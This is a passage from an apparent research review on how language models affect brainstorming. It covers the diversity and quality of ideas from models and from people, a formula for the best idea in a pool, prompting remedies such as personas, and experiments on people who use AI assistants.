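3. A model has no reputation to lose, so embarrassment won't stop it from posting a silly idea. The people in the group still have colleagues reading what they write. Replacing some of those colleagues with a model should raise each remaining person's output, especially if that person is socially anxious, but adding a model to an unchanged group should not. If people produce less when they believe that the model scores their contributions, they are treating it as a judge.

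4. Free riding and matching lead to opposite predictions about a fast model. Next to a model's 40 ideas, an employee's sixth idea looks dispensable, but the model also sets a high standard to match. An experimenter could give some groups a model that posts five ideas and others one that posts 40. If people write more alongside the faster model, that favours matching, and if they write less, that favours free riding. Free riding should also shrink when the experimenter counts each person's ideas separately.

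5. The range of a group's ideas should follow the range of the model's ideas. If it posts only planters and terrariums, people should cover fewer categories and explore them more deeply, while a varied list should broaden their search. Who wrote the ideas should not matter. If identical ideas have a different effect under a colleague's name, then people's beliefs about AI play a part that SIAM leaves out.

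6. Groups that use the same model with similar prompts get similar cues, so the ideas that people in different groups write should become more alike, even after the experimenter removes everything the model wrote. Different AI ideas for each group should prevent this. If the people's own ideas differ as much between groups as they do without a model, any homogenization comes from the model's contributions alone.

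7. A model that reads the board before it posts should make groups less alike than one that sees only the task. Deng and colleagues compare the way a model builds on the preceding text with human association, in which earlier ideas shape later ones. A model that reads a board full of lamps may therefore become anchored on lamps, which narrows that group's pool but gives other groups something different. If models that have read the boards post equally similar ideas to all groups, the shared training outweighs the context.

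8. Telling people to think differently from the model should have little effect. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* cites an experiment in which people stuck just as closely to examples after an instruction not to conform to them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that instructions to diversify work on language models but hardly at all on people who have settled into a line of thinking. Having people write their own lists before they see the model's should work better, because no AI idea has yet become a cue. The prediction fails if a warning does as much good as a period of working alone.

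9. People should enjoy sessions with a model more and keep going longer, whether or not their ideas improve. Nijstad and Stroebe hold that satisfaction and persistence depend on how often people draw a blank, and the British Psychological Society summarises a related suggestion that working in a group gives people a sense of continuous activity, even when they contribute little. A model that fills every silence should strengthen that sense. If people are more satisfied only when their own ideas have improved, this explanation is wrong.

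### Diversity within groups and across them

The prediction about similar cues implies that an AI member can make each group's ideas more diverse while making the ideas of all the groups combined less diverse. Suppose that ten groups each come up with ideas in 10 categories, and that no two groups share a category. Together they cover 100. If each group then gets an AI member that contributes ideas in the same five new categories, and drops four of its own because members spend their time developing the model's suggestions, every group covers 6 + 5 = 11 categories, one more than before. But the ten groups together cover only 10 × 6 + 5 = 65.

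| | Categories per group | Categories across ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| No AI member | 10 | 100 |
| Same five AI categories, groups drop four of their own | 11 | 65 |
| Same five AI categories, groups drop none | 15 | 105 |
| Five different AI categories for each group, groups drop four | 11 | 110 |

The third row shows that repeating the same suggestions to every group can't by itself reduce the total number of categories. The total falls from 100 to 65 because people abandon 40 of their own categories and the model adds only five. To predict homogenization in this sense, a researcher needs to know how many human ideas the model displaces. Average semantic distance can fall even when no categories are lost, because more pairs of ideas come from the same five categories.

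The harm also appears with only two groups, which in this example together cover 17 categories instead of 20. But the example exaggerates the loss, since real groups share many categories. If all ten jar teams would have thought of storage anyway, nine of them could drop it without shrinking the combined pool. The model does the most damage if it displaces rare ideas, such as the musician's jar flute, and very little if it displaces ideas that other groups still have.

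### Why companies care about the best idea

A firm can discard its bad ideas, so a wide range of ideas matters mainly because it may include a very good one. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* argues that a firm developing products would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 good ones. The paper builds on a model by Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in which creation is a series of random draws from a distribution of quality, followed by a selection.

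In an experiment with 44 students, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich found that ideas from hybrid groups, whose members began alone, scored 0.27 points higher on average than ideas from teams, on a ten-point scale of business value. The gap grew to 0.85 points for each group's top five ideas, partly because the hybrid groups produced more than twice as many ideas.

Their mathematics assumes that the draws are independent, so the quality of one idea carries no information about the quality of the next. They give a reason to doubt this for similar ideas. An idea's quality depends on the need it meets and the solution it offers, so two ideas that share either one will probably be about equally good. If nobody wants to put candles in jars, the candle holder, the lantern and the tea-light stand all fail.

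### A formula for the best idea

Suppose that a group has *n* ideas whose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that the qualities of any two ideas have correlation *r*, which is zero or positive. A standard way to write such variables, given for example in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), splits each into a shared part and a part of its own:

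$$X_i = m + s\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right)$$

Here $X_i$ is the quality of idea *i*, and $Z_0$ and all the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part, $Z_0$, might be how much customers like anything made from a jar. It is the same for every idea in the pool, so it can't affect which idea is best. The best idea is the one with the highest $Z_i$:

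$$\max_i X_i = m + s\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + s\sqrt{1-r}\,\max_i Z_i$$

Averaged over many sessions, $Z_0$ is 0. If *c(n)* stands for the average of the highest of *n* independent draws, the expected quality of the best idea is

$$E[\text{best}] = m + s\sqrt{1-r}\;c(n)$$

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to get the moments of ordered correlated variables from the uncorrelated case. *c(n)* has no exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. Its value is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 1.87 for 20, 2.16 for 40 and 2.75 for 200, so each further idea adds less than the one before.

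If a group produces 20 independent ideas without AI, the best one has an expected quality 1.87 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. Suppose a model raises that mean by 0.4 SD and also makes the ideas more alike.

| | Mean | Correlation *r* | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0 | 1.87 |
| With AI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.07 |
| With AI | 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| With AI | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.72 |

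With AI, the average idea is better in all three cases, but the best idea improves only if the correlation between ideas stays below about 0.38. That threshold falls as the pool grows, because the best idea in a larger pool depends more on how much the ideas vary. If ten groups produce 20 ideas each and every pair of the 200 ideas has the same correlation, the threshold is about 0.27. On average, a model could therefore improve the best idea in each group and still worsen the best idea in a company-wide contest.

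A group can make up for similar ideas by producing more of them. At a correlation of 0.5, a group with the model would need 33 ideas instead of 20 to match the group without it, and the model can write the extra 13 in seconds. This assumes that the extra ideas are no more alike than the first 20.

The formula makes several other simplifications. Quality may not follow a bell curve, and variety would be more valuable if extraordinary ideas were more common than the curve implies. People's ideas without AI are also unlikely to be fully independent. If their correlation is 0.1 instead of 0, the break-even correlation for the group with AI rises from 0.38 to 0.46. The example also keeps the spread of quality, *s*, the same with and without the model, but a model that rarely produces terrible or brilliant ideas would reduce it.

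Correlation is also only a stand-in for overlap, because it describes how similar two ideas are in quality. An average cosine similarity of 0.5 between the texts of ideas does not mean that *r* is 0.5. An experimenter can avoid the problem by measuring the spread of quality within each pool, which is $s\sqrt{1-r}$ in the model. With 20 ideas and a gain of 0.4 SD in the mean, the best idea gets worse if that spread shrinks by more than about 21 percent, whether because the ideas are similar or because few are extreme.

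Finally, the formula assumes that the group recognises its best idea. A group that chooses at random can expect an idea of average quality, so it gains the full 0.4 SD from the model however alike the ideas are. For groups in between, the formula needs one more factor, *q*, the correlation within the pool between the group's judgment of an idea and its true quality:

$$E[\text{chosen}] = m + q\,s\sqrt{1-r}\;c(n)$$

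Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich found rank correlations below 0.2 between groups' rankings of their own ideas and the ratings of outside judges. With *q* at 0.2, the group without AI can expect to choose an idea of quality 0.37, and the group with AI one of 0.66, even with *r* at 0.5. With *r* at 0.5, adding the model lowers the expected quality of the chosen idea only if *q* is above 0.73. By this reasoning, a company that tests its ideas carefully on customers has more to lose from a pool of similar ideas than a team that picks a favourite at the end of a meeting.

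## How varied the ideas of language models are

By the formula for the best idea, a model's contribution to a group depends on the average quality of its ideas and how widely that quality varies. Terwiesch and colleagues measured both for GPT-4's ideas and students' ideas. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 MBA students at an American university proposed products that college students might buy for $50 or less. The researchers later drew 200 of these ideas at random. They gave GPT-4 the same instructions and collected 100 ideas, then collected another 100 after showing it six ideas that had scored well in earlier courses. College-age Americans recruited through the survey website Prolific rated how likely they were to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea.

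The students' ideas had an average purchase probability of 40 percent. GPT-4's averaged 46 percent when it was given only the students' instructions and 49 percent when it was also given the examples. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, so its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth. Quality varied about as much in all three pools, although ratings from 20 people are noisy enough to hide a slightly narrower spread among GPT-4's ideas.

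Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 simply wrote better sales pitches by having it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. Purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. MBA students practise pitching, though, so rewriting might help other people's ideas more. Another panel rated the students' ideas slightly more novel, at 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 37 and 36 for GPT-4's.

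The difference in variety was much larger. The average cosine similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4, or 0.43 when given examples. After a language model rewrote all 400 ideas in the same style, 80 to 90 percent of that gap remained. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed data from three earlier studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and people's ideas were more varied in every comparison.

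GPT-4's ideas could be this similar and still vary as much in quality, because two desk organizers with similar descriptions can sell very differently. The farther a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the lower its purchase intent, so the kinds of ideas GPT-4 missed also seem to have been worse. In this contest, the lack of variety did not visibly harm the best ideas.

### Why separate sessions repeat each other

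To explain the lack of variety, Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people on Prolific and excluded those who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, where they might have been consulting a chatbot. The remaining 99 each entered ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. In each of 99 separate sessions, GPT-4o also produced ten ideas one at a time and could see its earlier ones. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of fitness area, psychological need and product form, and the model's covered 89.

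According to Deng and colleagues, people's ideas vary partly because people hold different knowledge. A birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, which would not occur to most software engineers. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, birdwatchers included, but training merges all of it into a single distribution. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, averaged across raters, which pulls it toward what most people like, and every new session starts from that same model.

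To isolate this cause, the researchers looked only at the first idea from each person or session, which no earlier ideas could have influenced. On average, ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. First ideas from ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, covered 4.2.

The other cause is fixation within a session. If a model's first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, the next few are likely to have sensors and tracking too. Deng and colleagues measured fixation by counting how many new categories, up to three, each further idea added. People and GPT-4o both averaged 1.02, so GPT-4o was no more fixated than people, and its limited variety arose between sessions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat more fixated, at 0.90.

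This suggests that four employees of the jar company who each open a new chat and ask for one idea will get a less varied set than one employee who asks for a long list. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity by average semantic distance and found that GPT-4o scored 0.68 when it wrote ideas in batches of 100, but only 0.45 when it wrote each idea in a separate session. Within a batch, the model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas. Private use of an AI assistant is closer to the separate sessions, while an AI member that posts to one board is closer to the batch.

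### The same ideas from different companies

If sessions converge because they draw on the same knowledge, switching products may not help, since AI companies train their models on much of the same internet text. Wenger and Kenett tested this with 102 people and 22 models in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which PNAS Nexus published in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. People and models listed uses for objects such as a fork or a hammer, wrote chains of associated words, and named ten unrelated nouns. The main comparison included one model from each of seven companies.

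Individual models were about as original as individual people, but their ideas were more alike. The average semantic distance between two people's lists of uses was 0.74, compared with 0.46 between two companies' models. The gap was similar for the word chains and smaller for the nouns (0.82 against 0.67). Wenger and Kenett had joined all of a respondent's uses for an object into one text, so shared habits of wording could explain part of the difference. When they kept only one-word answers, the gap was still large, at 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models. Five versions of Meta's Llama were hardly closer to each other than the seven companies' models were (0.441 against 0.445).

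A team whose members use four different AI products shouldn't expect the variety of four different people. Terwiesch and colleagues combined 25 ideas from each of four models, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The mixed pool scored 0.763 for diversity, statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773, but the four models already averaged 0.74 on their own. About three quarters of the pairs in the mixed pool join ideas from different companies' models, and those pairs must be about 0.77 apart for the pool to reach 0.763. An idea from another company's model was therefore only slightly farther away than another idea from the same model. Mixing still protects against picking a bad model, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.50 by itself because it kept proposing desk organizers.

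Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found even more striking similarity in answers to 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. The average cosine similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in describing a line of iPhone cases. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that these figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8.

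This objection doesn't explain all of the convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. They note that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, so Wenger and Kenett's evidence is more useful for comparing models with humans.

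Studies disagree on whether newer models are more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues found that scores improved from 0.59 for the March 2023 GPT-4 to 0.76 for the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, but the newest model they tested came out in February 2025. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternate Uses Test, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the 100 questions from Jiang and colleagues, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to 0.32.

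Both trends could be real, because each model might produce a wider range of ideas while all the models produce much the same ideas. Deng and colleagues found that two models from 2026 covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o when they had no special instructions, which is evidence against steady improvement. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers are becoming more alike, but this does not establish their conclusion that models are becoming less creative. They collected one answer per model to each question and did not control for length, so some of the trend could come from models adopting a similar format.

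### Remedies

Researchers have tried to get more varied ideas from models by making their word choices more random. One way is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. In tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's diversity score from 0.62 to 0.68, but beyond 1 the output often became nonsense. Deng and colleagues raised it to 1.5 and gained eight combinations, for a total of 97; at 2.0 the text was often too garbled to sort into categories. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett had the same problem. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which raises the cutoff for improbable words when the model gives one word a high probability, but 61 percent of the answer pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8.

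Starting each session differently works better. Deng and colleagues gave each session a persona, which is a description of a person whose perspective the model should adopt. One set of 99 personas described well-known figures in the fitness business, such as the founder of Lululemon. The other was drawn at random from a public collection of invented people, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The invented personas led to more varied ideas. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because texts often mention famous founders together, so their names lead a model to similar ideas.

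The description in an ordinary persona stays in view for the whole session, so it also anchors every later idea, and each further idea added only 0.88 new categories instead of 1.02. To counter this, the researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before giving its answer. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then wrote full descriptions. This raised the rate to 1.35 without a persona and to 1.07 with one. The table shows how many combinations about 990 ideas covered under each set of instructions. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations.

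| Instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Revise short titles first | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Famous personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revised titles | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Revising did not make people's ideas more varied. Deng and colleagues had a new group write ten short ideas and then change each one as much as possible. The 83 people they analysed covered 184 combinations, while the same number of people who only listed their ideas covered 196. This fits the prediction that instructions to think differently do little for people who have settled into a line of thought. The model's gain from revising may be smaller in ordinary use than in the main experiment, where it wrote all ten ideas at once. When it wrote them one at a time, revising added less to the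 variety the personas had already produced.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on GPT-4o, which scored 0.679 without any. Each was meant to broaden the pool.

| Remedy | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| A problem from a student's idea, with a new solution | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints, such as folding flat | 0.735 |
| Revise short titles first | 0.698 |
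| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Make each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

Adding sonnets to the prompt hardly made the ideas more varied, so a random addition seems to need some connection with the task. Asking for bolder ideas, an approach borrowed from Osborn's rule about wild ideas, made the pool less varied. Many of the revised products had an added scent, apparently because the model makes products bolder in much the same way each time. More eccentric personas, including Martians, produced ideas that were less like the students' but still similar to one another.

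The problems taken from students' ideas suggest a way for a group to divide the work. The jar company's employees could list nuisances from their own kitchens, and the model could propose solutions to each. Terwiesch and colleagues only simulated this by showing the model 100 finished student ideas, so they could not observe how people would respond to its suggestions.

Another approach is to ask for many more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea, and found that the average fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous, since ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only an eighth. The student idea farthest from any GPT-4o idea was still at a distance of 0.711, down from 0.762.

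A more technical remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several answers with an estimated probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it did about as well as asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, for instance, asking for all the answers covered 93 percent of the possible answers, and a version of verbalized sampling covered 87 percent. With a smaller Llama model, the verbalized version was slightly ahead.

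### Whether prompting can match people

Deng and colleagues conclude that prompting can make a model's ideas more varied than people's, but Wenger and Kenett found that it barely helps. They told all seven models to be imaginative and bold, and promised them $200 for the highest score on the creativity test. The average distance between the models' lists rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still far below the 0.74 for people. An instruction to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.49, so some of the gain may have come from changing the wording rather than from asking for creativity.

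The main difference between the studies is that Wenger and Kenett gave every model the same instruction, whereas Deng and colleagues gave every session a different persona. A shared instruction can push all the sessions in one direction, as when the request for bolder products produced so many scents. Deng and colleagues' results support this explanation. Telling every session to revise its titles left all three models short of the 208 combinations people produced, while different ordinary personas brought them to between 198 and 215 without any request for variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) is also consistent with this explanation, because its prompts against fixation made single ideas more novel, but models from different companies still proposed similar, mostly digital solutions.

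Personas don't always make ideas more varied, though. In one of the earlier studies that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-4 generated business ideas for reducing waste, and random personas made its ideas more alike in all four comparisons. In one, the average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Terwiesch and colleagues do not explain why their own personas had the opposite effect.

The comparison also depends on how diversity is measured. Personas combined with revised titles beat people on the number of combinations, but Deng and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how similar each idea was to the average of the rest of its pool. By that measure, people's ideas were more diverse than those of any of the three models, though only narrowly for Gemini. Deng and colleagues trust the categories more because embeddings are sensitive to wording. That is reasonable, but the categories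 also reflect their own choices, which they made with the help of a language model. It is safer to claim that models match people than that they surpass them.

The tasks differed as well. Wenger and Kenett's participants found uses for one object at a time, and the researchers compared whole lists. Deng and colleagues asked for any fitness product and compared single ideas. Personas may help more with a broad task, where a nurse and a librarian would notice different needs, than with finding uses for a hammer. Nobody has run both kinds of prompt on both tasks, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the tasks.

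It is also unclear whether the more varied ideas are good. Terwiesch and colleagues collected purchase ratings for GPT-4's original ideas but scored the ideas from their remedies only on diversity, and Deng and colleagues didn't measure quality at all. The students' ideas that differed most from GPT-4's got lower purchase ratings, so a persona that leads a model to produce similar ideas may reduce its advantage in quality.

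## Experiments on people who each consult an AI

People who consult a language model can ignore its suggestions, change them or combine them with their own ideas, so they may repeat each other less than the model repeats itself. To test this, researchers have people work separately, give some of them an AI assistant, and compare the pooled ideas of those with and without it. As in the experiments of the 1950s, the people whose ideas are pooled form a nominal group.

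### Story ideas from GPT-4

In the first widely cited experiment of this kind, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people in the United Kingdom each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers worked unaided, another third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Every request for a given topic sent GPT-4 the same instruction, and writers could not change it, reply to the model or paste its text into their stories. Of the 100 writers who could have one idea, 82 took it, and 93 of the 98 who could have five took at least one.

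Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. When writers had access to five AI ideas, novelty ratings rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 on a nine-point scale. Usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was, rose from about 5.0 to 5.5. The gains from a single idea were smaller. Writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI help.

Nearly all of the gain went to less creative writers. Before the task, everyone took a quick creativity test that asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. With up to five AI ideas, low scorers' stories improved by about 11 percent on both novelty and usefulness. This brought them level with the high scorers' stories, which hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that the AI ideas let anyone write better stories than creative people write alone. So average quality probably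 rose while the spread shrank, and a publisher looking for one outstanding story may have gained nothing.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories were 0.87 points closer to the average than unaided stories were when writers could have one AI idea, and 0.72 points closer when they could have five. Unaided stories spanned 8.1 points on this scale, so each shift is about a tenth of that range. Stories written with access to AI ideas were also about 4 points closer to the idea their writer had seen than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Shared subject matter can't explain that gap, so the AI ideas anchored the writers to some extent.

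Anchoring makes stories converge only if the writers are anchored on similar ideas. The AI ideas probably were similar, because each topic used one fixed instruction. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment with 300 story plots from ten different AI personas. It concludes that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone output from the same set-up, rather than from the model itself. This supports the prediction that giving users different AI ideas prevents homogenization.

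Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. If a writer learns that AI ideas earn her better ratings, she will use them again. As other writers do the same, published stories become more alike.

The incentive in this argument is weaker than it looks. Writers did not think their stories were better with AI, and those who rated their own work poorly were no more likely to ask for ideas, so readers or publishers would have to teach them to use it. The collective loss is also an inference, because each rater read only six randomly drawn stories, too few to show whether readers would tire of AI-assisted stories. If readers don't mind the similarity, there is no dilemma. The loss is easier to see in a contest for new uses of a jar, where each entrant submits a better idea but the organiser, who hoped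 for 50 different ideas, may receive 20.

### ChatGPT against web search

Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung (2024) studied everyday problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenage niece, finding a use for an old tennis racket or inventing a dining table that nobody sells yet. Some participants used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and others used a web search or no tool. According to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*, two panels judged the ideas without knowing their origin, one from the same population as the participants and the other made up of experts with more than five years of business experience. Both found the ChatGPT users' ideas more creative, on average by 15 percent according to Rice Business' *AI Is Providing a Fresh Perspective to Everyday Problems*. These ideas tended to improve on existing things and were seldom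 radically new.

In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the calculations on the original data and got the same numbers, with gains of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations depending on the experiment. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical idea from a ChatGPT user would be rated higher than 63 percent of the comparison ideas in the experiment with the smallest gain and 97 percent in the one with the largest.

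People seem to have added very little to ChatGPT's answers. Lee and Chung found that ideas scored about the same whether or not people modified them. In one of their experiments, Prochazka and colleagues found no correlation between the time a ChatGPT user spent and the rating of the idea (*r* = −0.08). Time is a crude sign of effort, since a slow participant may have been distracted. But if people did add little, a pool of ideas from ChatGPT users is close to a pool of answers from separate ChatGPT sessions, and separate sessions repeat each other.

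In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch tested this by reanalysing the ideas from Lee and Chung's experiments. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they measured diversity with a Google tool that scores how similar texts are in meaning, and other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. All 45 draw on the same five experiments, so they are far from independent, but chance alone would have produced only one or two such results.

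The most striking case was the task of inventing a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 percent of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine people who had never met named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Nine people would not invent that name independently, so it must have come from the model.

One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. Meincke and his coauthors suggest that its task was so constrained that ideas had little room to vary. That may be right, but the task with the largest drop, devising a toy that must use a brick and a fan, also sounds constrained. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested, for example with a series of increasingly constrained tasks.

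The kind of model may also matter. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays with help from a language model. The essays became more alike only when the model had been further trained to follow instructions. This fits Deng and colleagues' suggestion that training on people's ratings pulls a model toward what most people like.

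### One person's list or everyone's pool

Doshi and Hauser had one story from each writer, so they could not tell whether AI also narrows the range of ideas that one person has, as it should if it causes fixation. Anderson and colleagues could, because they collected lists. Their participants had eight minutes for each problem, such as how to make a jigsaw puzzle more engaging, or what would happen if gravity became very weak. With ChatGPT, the average distance between a person's ideas and the center of everyone's ideas was 0.24, compared with 0.28 with the deck of cryptic advice cards, which is a difference of about half a standard deviation. The distance to the center of the person's own list was 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.66 with the cards. (Ideas should normally lie closer to the center of their own list than to the center of everyone's, so the two kinds of distance are probably on different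 scales, and only the comparison between the tools means anything.)

This fits the finding that GPT-4o's limited variety arises between sessions, although 33 people are too few to rule out a small narrowing within lists. The experiment also had no group without a tool, so some of the gap may exist because the cards made people's ideas more varied, not because ChatGPT made them less varied. When Anderson and colleagues counted ideas that nobody else had, the difference was not significant (0.74 per person with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards).

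The video recordings show how people arrived at similar ideas without copying blindly. Of the 36 participants, 31 pasted the wording of the problem straight into ChatGPT, but only one of them then copied everything it wrote. Others picked the suggestions they liked, rephrased some of them or added ideas of their own. Because they were choosing from much the same suggestions, many of their ideas were still alike.

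Terwiesch advises people to vary their prompts because it takes almost no effort. But Anderson and colleagues found that participants who gave ChatGPT a role or an extra constraint had ideas just as similar to everyone else's as participants who only pasted in the problem. This is weak evidence against the advice, because both groups had a similarity score of 0.99, which left no room for a difference to show.

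Anderson and colleagues expected that the cards might cause more convergence than ChatGPT, since the deck is small and fixed, but ChatGPT caused more. They explain this by pointing out that users have to do more of the work with the cards. Somebody has to interpret "Turn it upside down" before it becomes an idea for a jigsaw puzzle, and two people will interpret it differently, whereas ChatGPT's answer to the same problem looks finished. Participants credited themselves with 64 percent of the responsibility for their ideas when they used the cards and 48 percent when they used ChatGPT. One way to reduce convergence would be an assistant that gives hints too vague to submit as answers.

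### Ideas that pass from person to person

The main contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with a different structure. It collected 3,414 ideas from 844 unpaid volunteers in 48 countries, many of whom came through a newsletter for creative professionals or a Reddit forum. For each of up to five objects, such as a tire or a shoe, volunteers saw some example uses, ranked them by creativity and then submitted one of their own.

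In the control condition, volunteers saw the six latest ideas from earlier volunteers in that condition, so each new idea became an example for the people who came next. Each chain of 20 people started with ideas from an older dataset, and there were seven chains for every object in every condition. In the other conditions, the examples also included ideas from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Volunteers saw two AI ideas in the low-exposure conditions and more in the high-exposure conditions, and half of the volunteers at each exposure level saw a label identifying the AI ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to write about five words per idea, like the people in the older dataset, so that length would not reveal which ideas came from AI.

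Seeing AI ideas had no effect on how original volunteers' own ideas were, even though ChatGPT's ideas had scored higher than people's in a preliminary check. The originality scores came from a model that agrees closely with human raters on these objects (correlations of 0.88 to 0.91). The test was fairly sensitive, with hundreds of ideas in each condition.

High exposure to AI ideas did increase the diversity of the volunteers' ideas. The researchers repeatedly drew 50 of the volunteers' ideas for each object and condition and took the median distance between pairs. They report the difference from the control condition as Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither condition tends to score higher. High exposure had an effect of 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without them. A value of 0.31 means that a pool from the AI condition would be more varied than a control pool about 65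 percent of the time. Low exposure had a much smaller effect without labels (0.11) and no significant effect with them. The pools contained only what the volunteers wrote, so the AI ideas did not raise the score simply by being in them.

The gap in diversity also widened along the chains. With distances multiplied by 100, diversity in the control condition fell by 0.39 points with each further person, or about 7 points over a whole chain. With high exposure to AI ideas, it rose by 0.14 to 0.18 points per person, or about 3 points over a chain. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people who see each other's ideas gradually converge, and that AI ideas partly reset this process.

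Their measure doesn't quite capture this, however, because at each step it compares ideas from parallel chains, whose members never saw one another's ideas. The decline therefore means that separate chains moved toward the same ideas, which is a form of homogenization. One would have to compare the ideas within each chain to learn whether it also kept repeating similar ideas.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks of people, AI agents or both that wrote stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories but became less diverse. The mixed networks began about as diverse as the human-only ones and finished as the most diverse. The stories measured in the mixed networks probably include those written by the AI agents. If so, the result is weaker evidence about what happens to people's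 ideas, because having two kinds of author may be enough to make the stories more varied.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What people without AI saw | How the AI ideas reached people | Diversity across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Nothing | One to five story ideas on request, from a fixed instruction | Fell |
| Lee and Chung, reanalysed by Meincke and coauthors | Nothing, or web search results | ChatGPT's answers to people's own questions | Fell in 37 of 45 comparisons |
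| Anderson and colleagues | Cards with cryptic advice | ChatGPT's answers to people's own questions | Fell |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Six ideas from earlier participants | Short examples, mixed with earlier participants' ideas | Rose with high exposure |

The last row is not a failed replication of the others, because its control group was already under an influence that narrows ideas.

 

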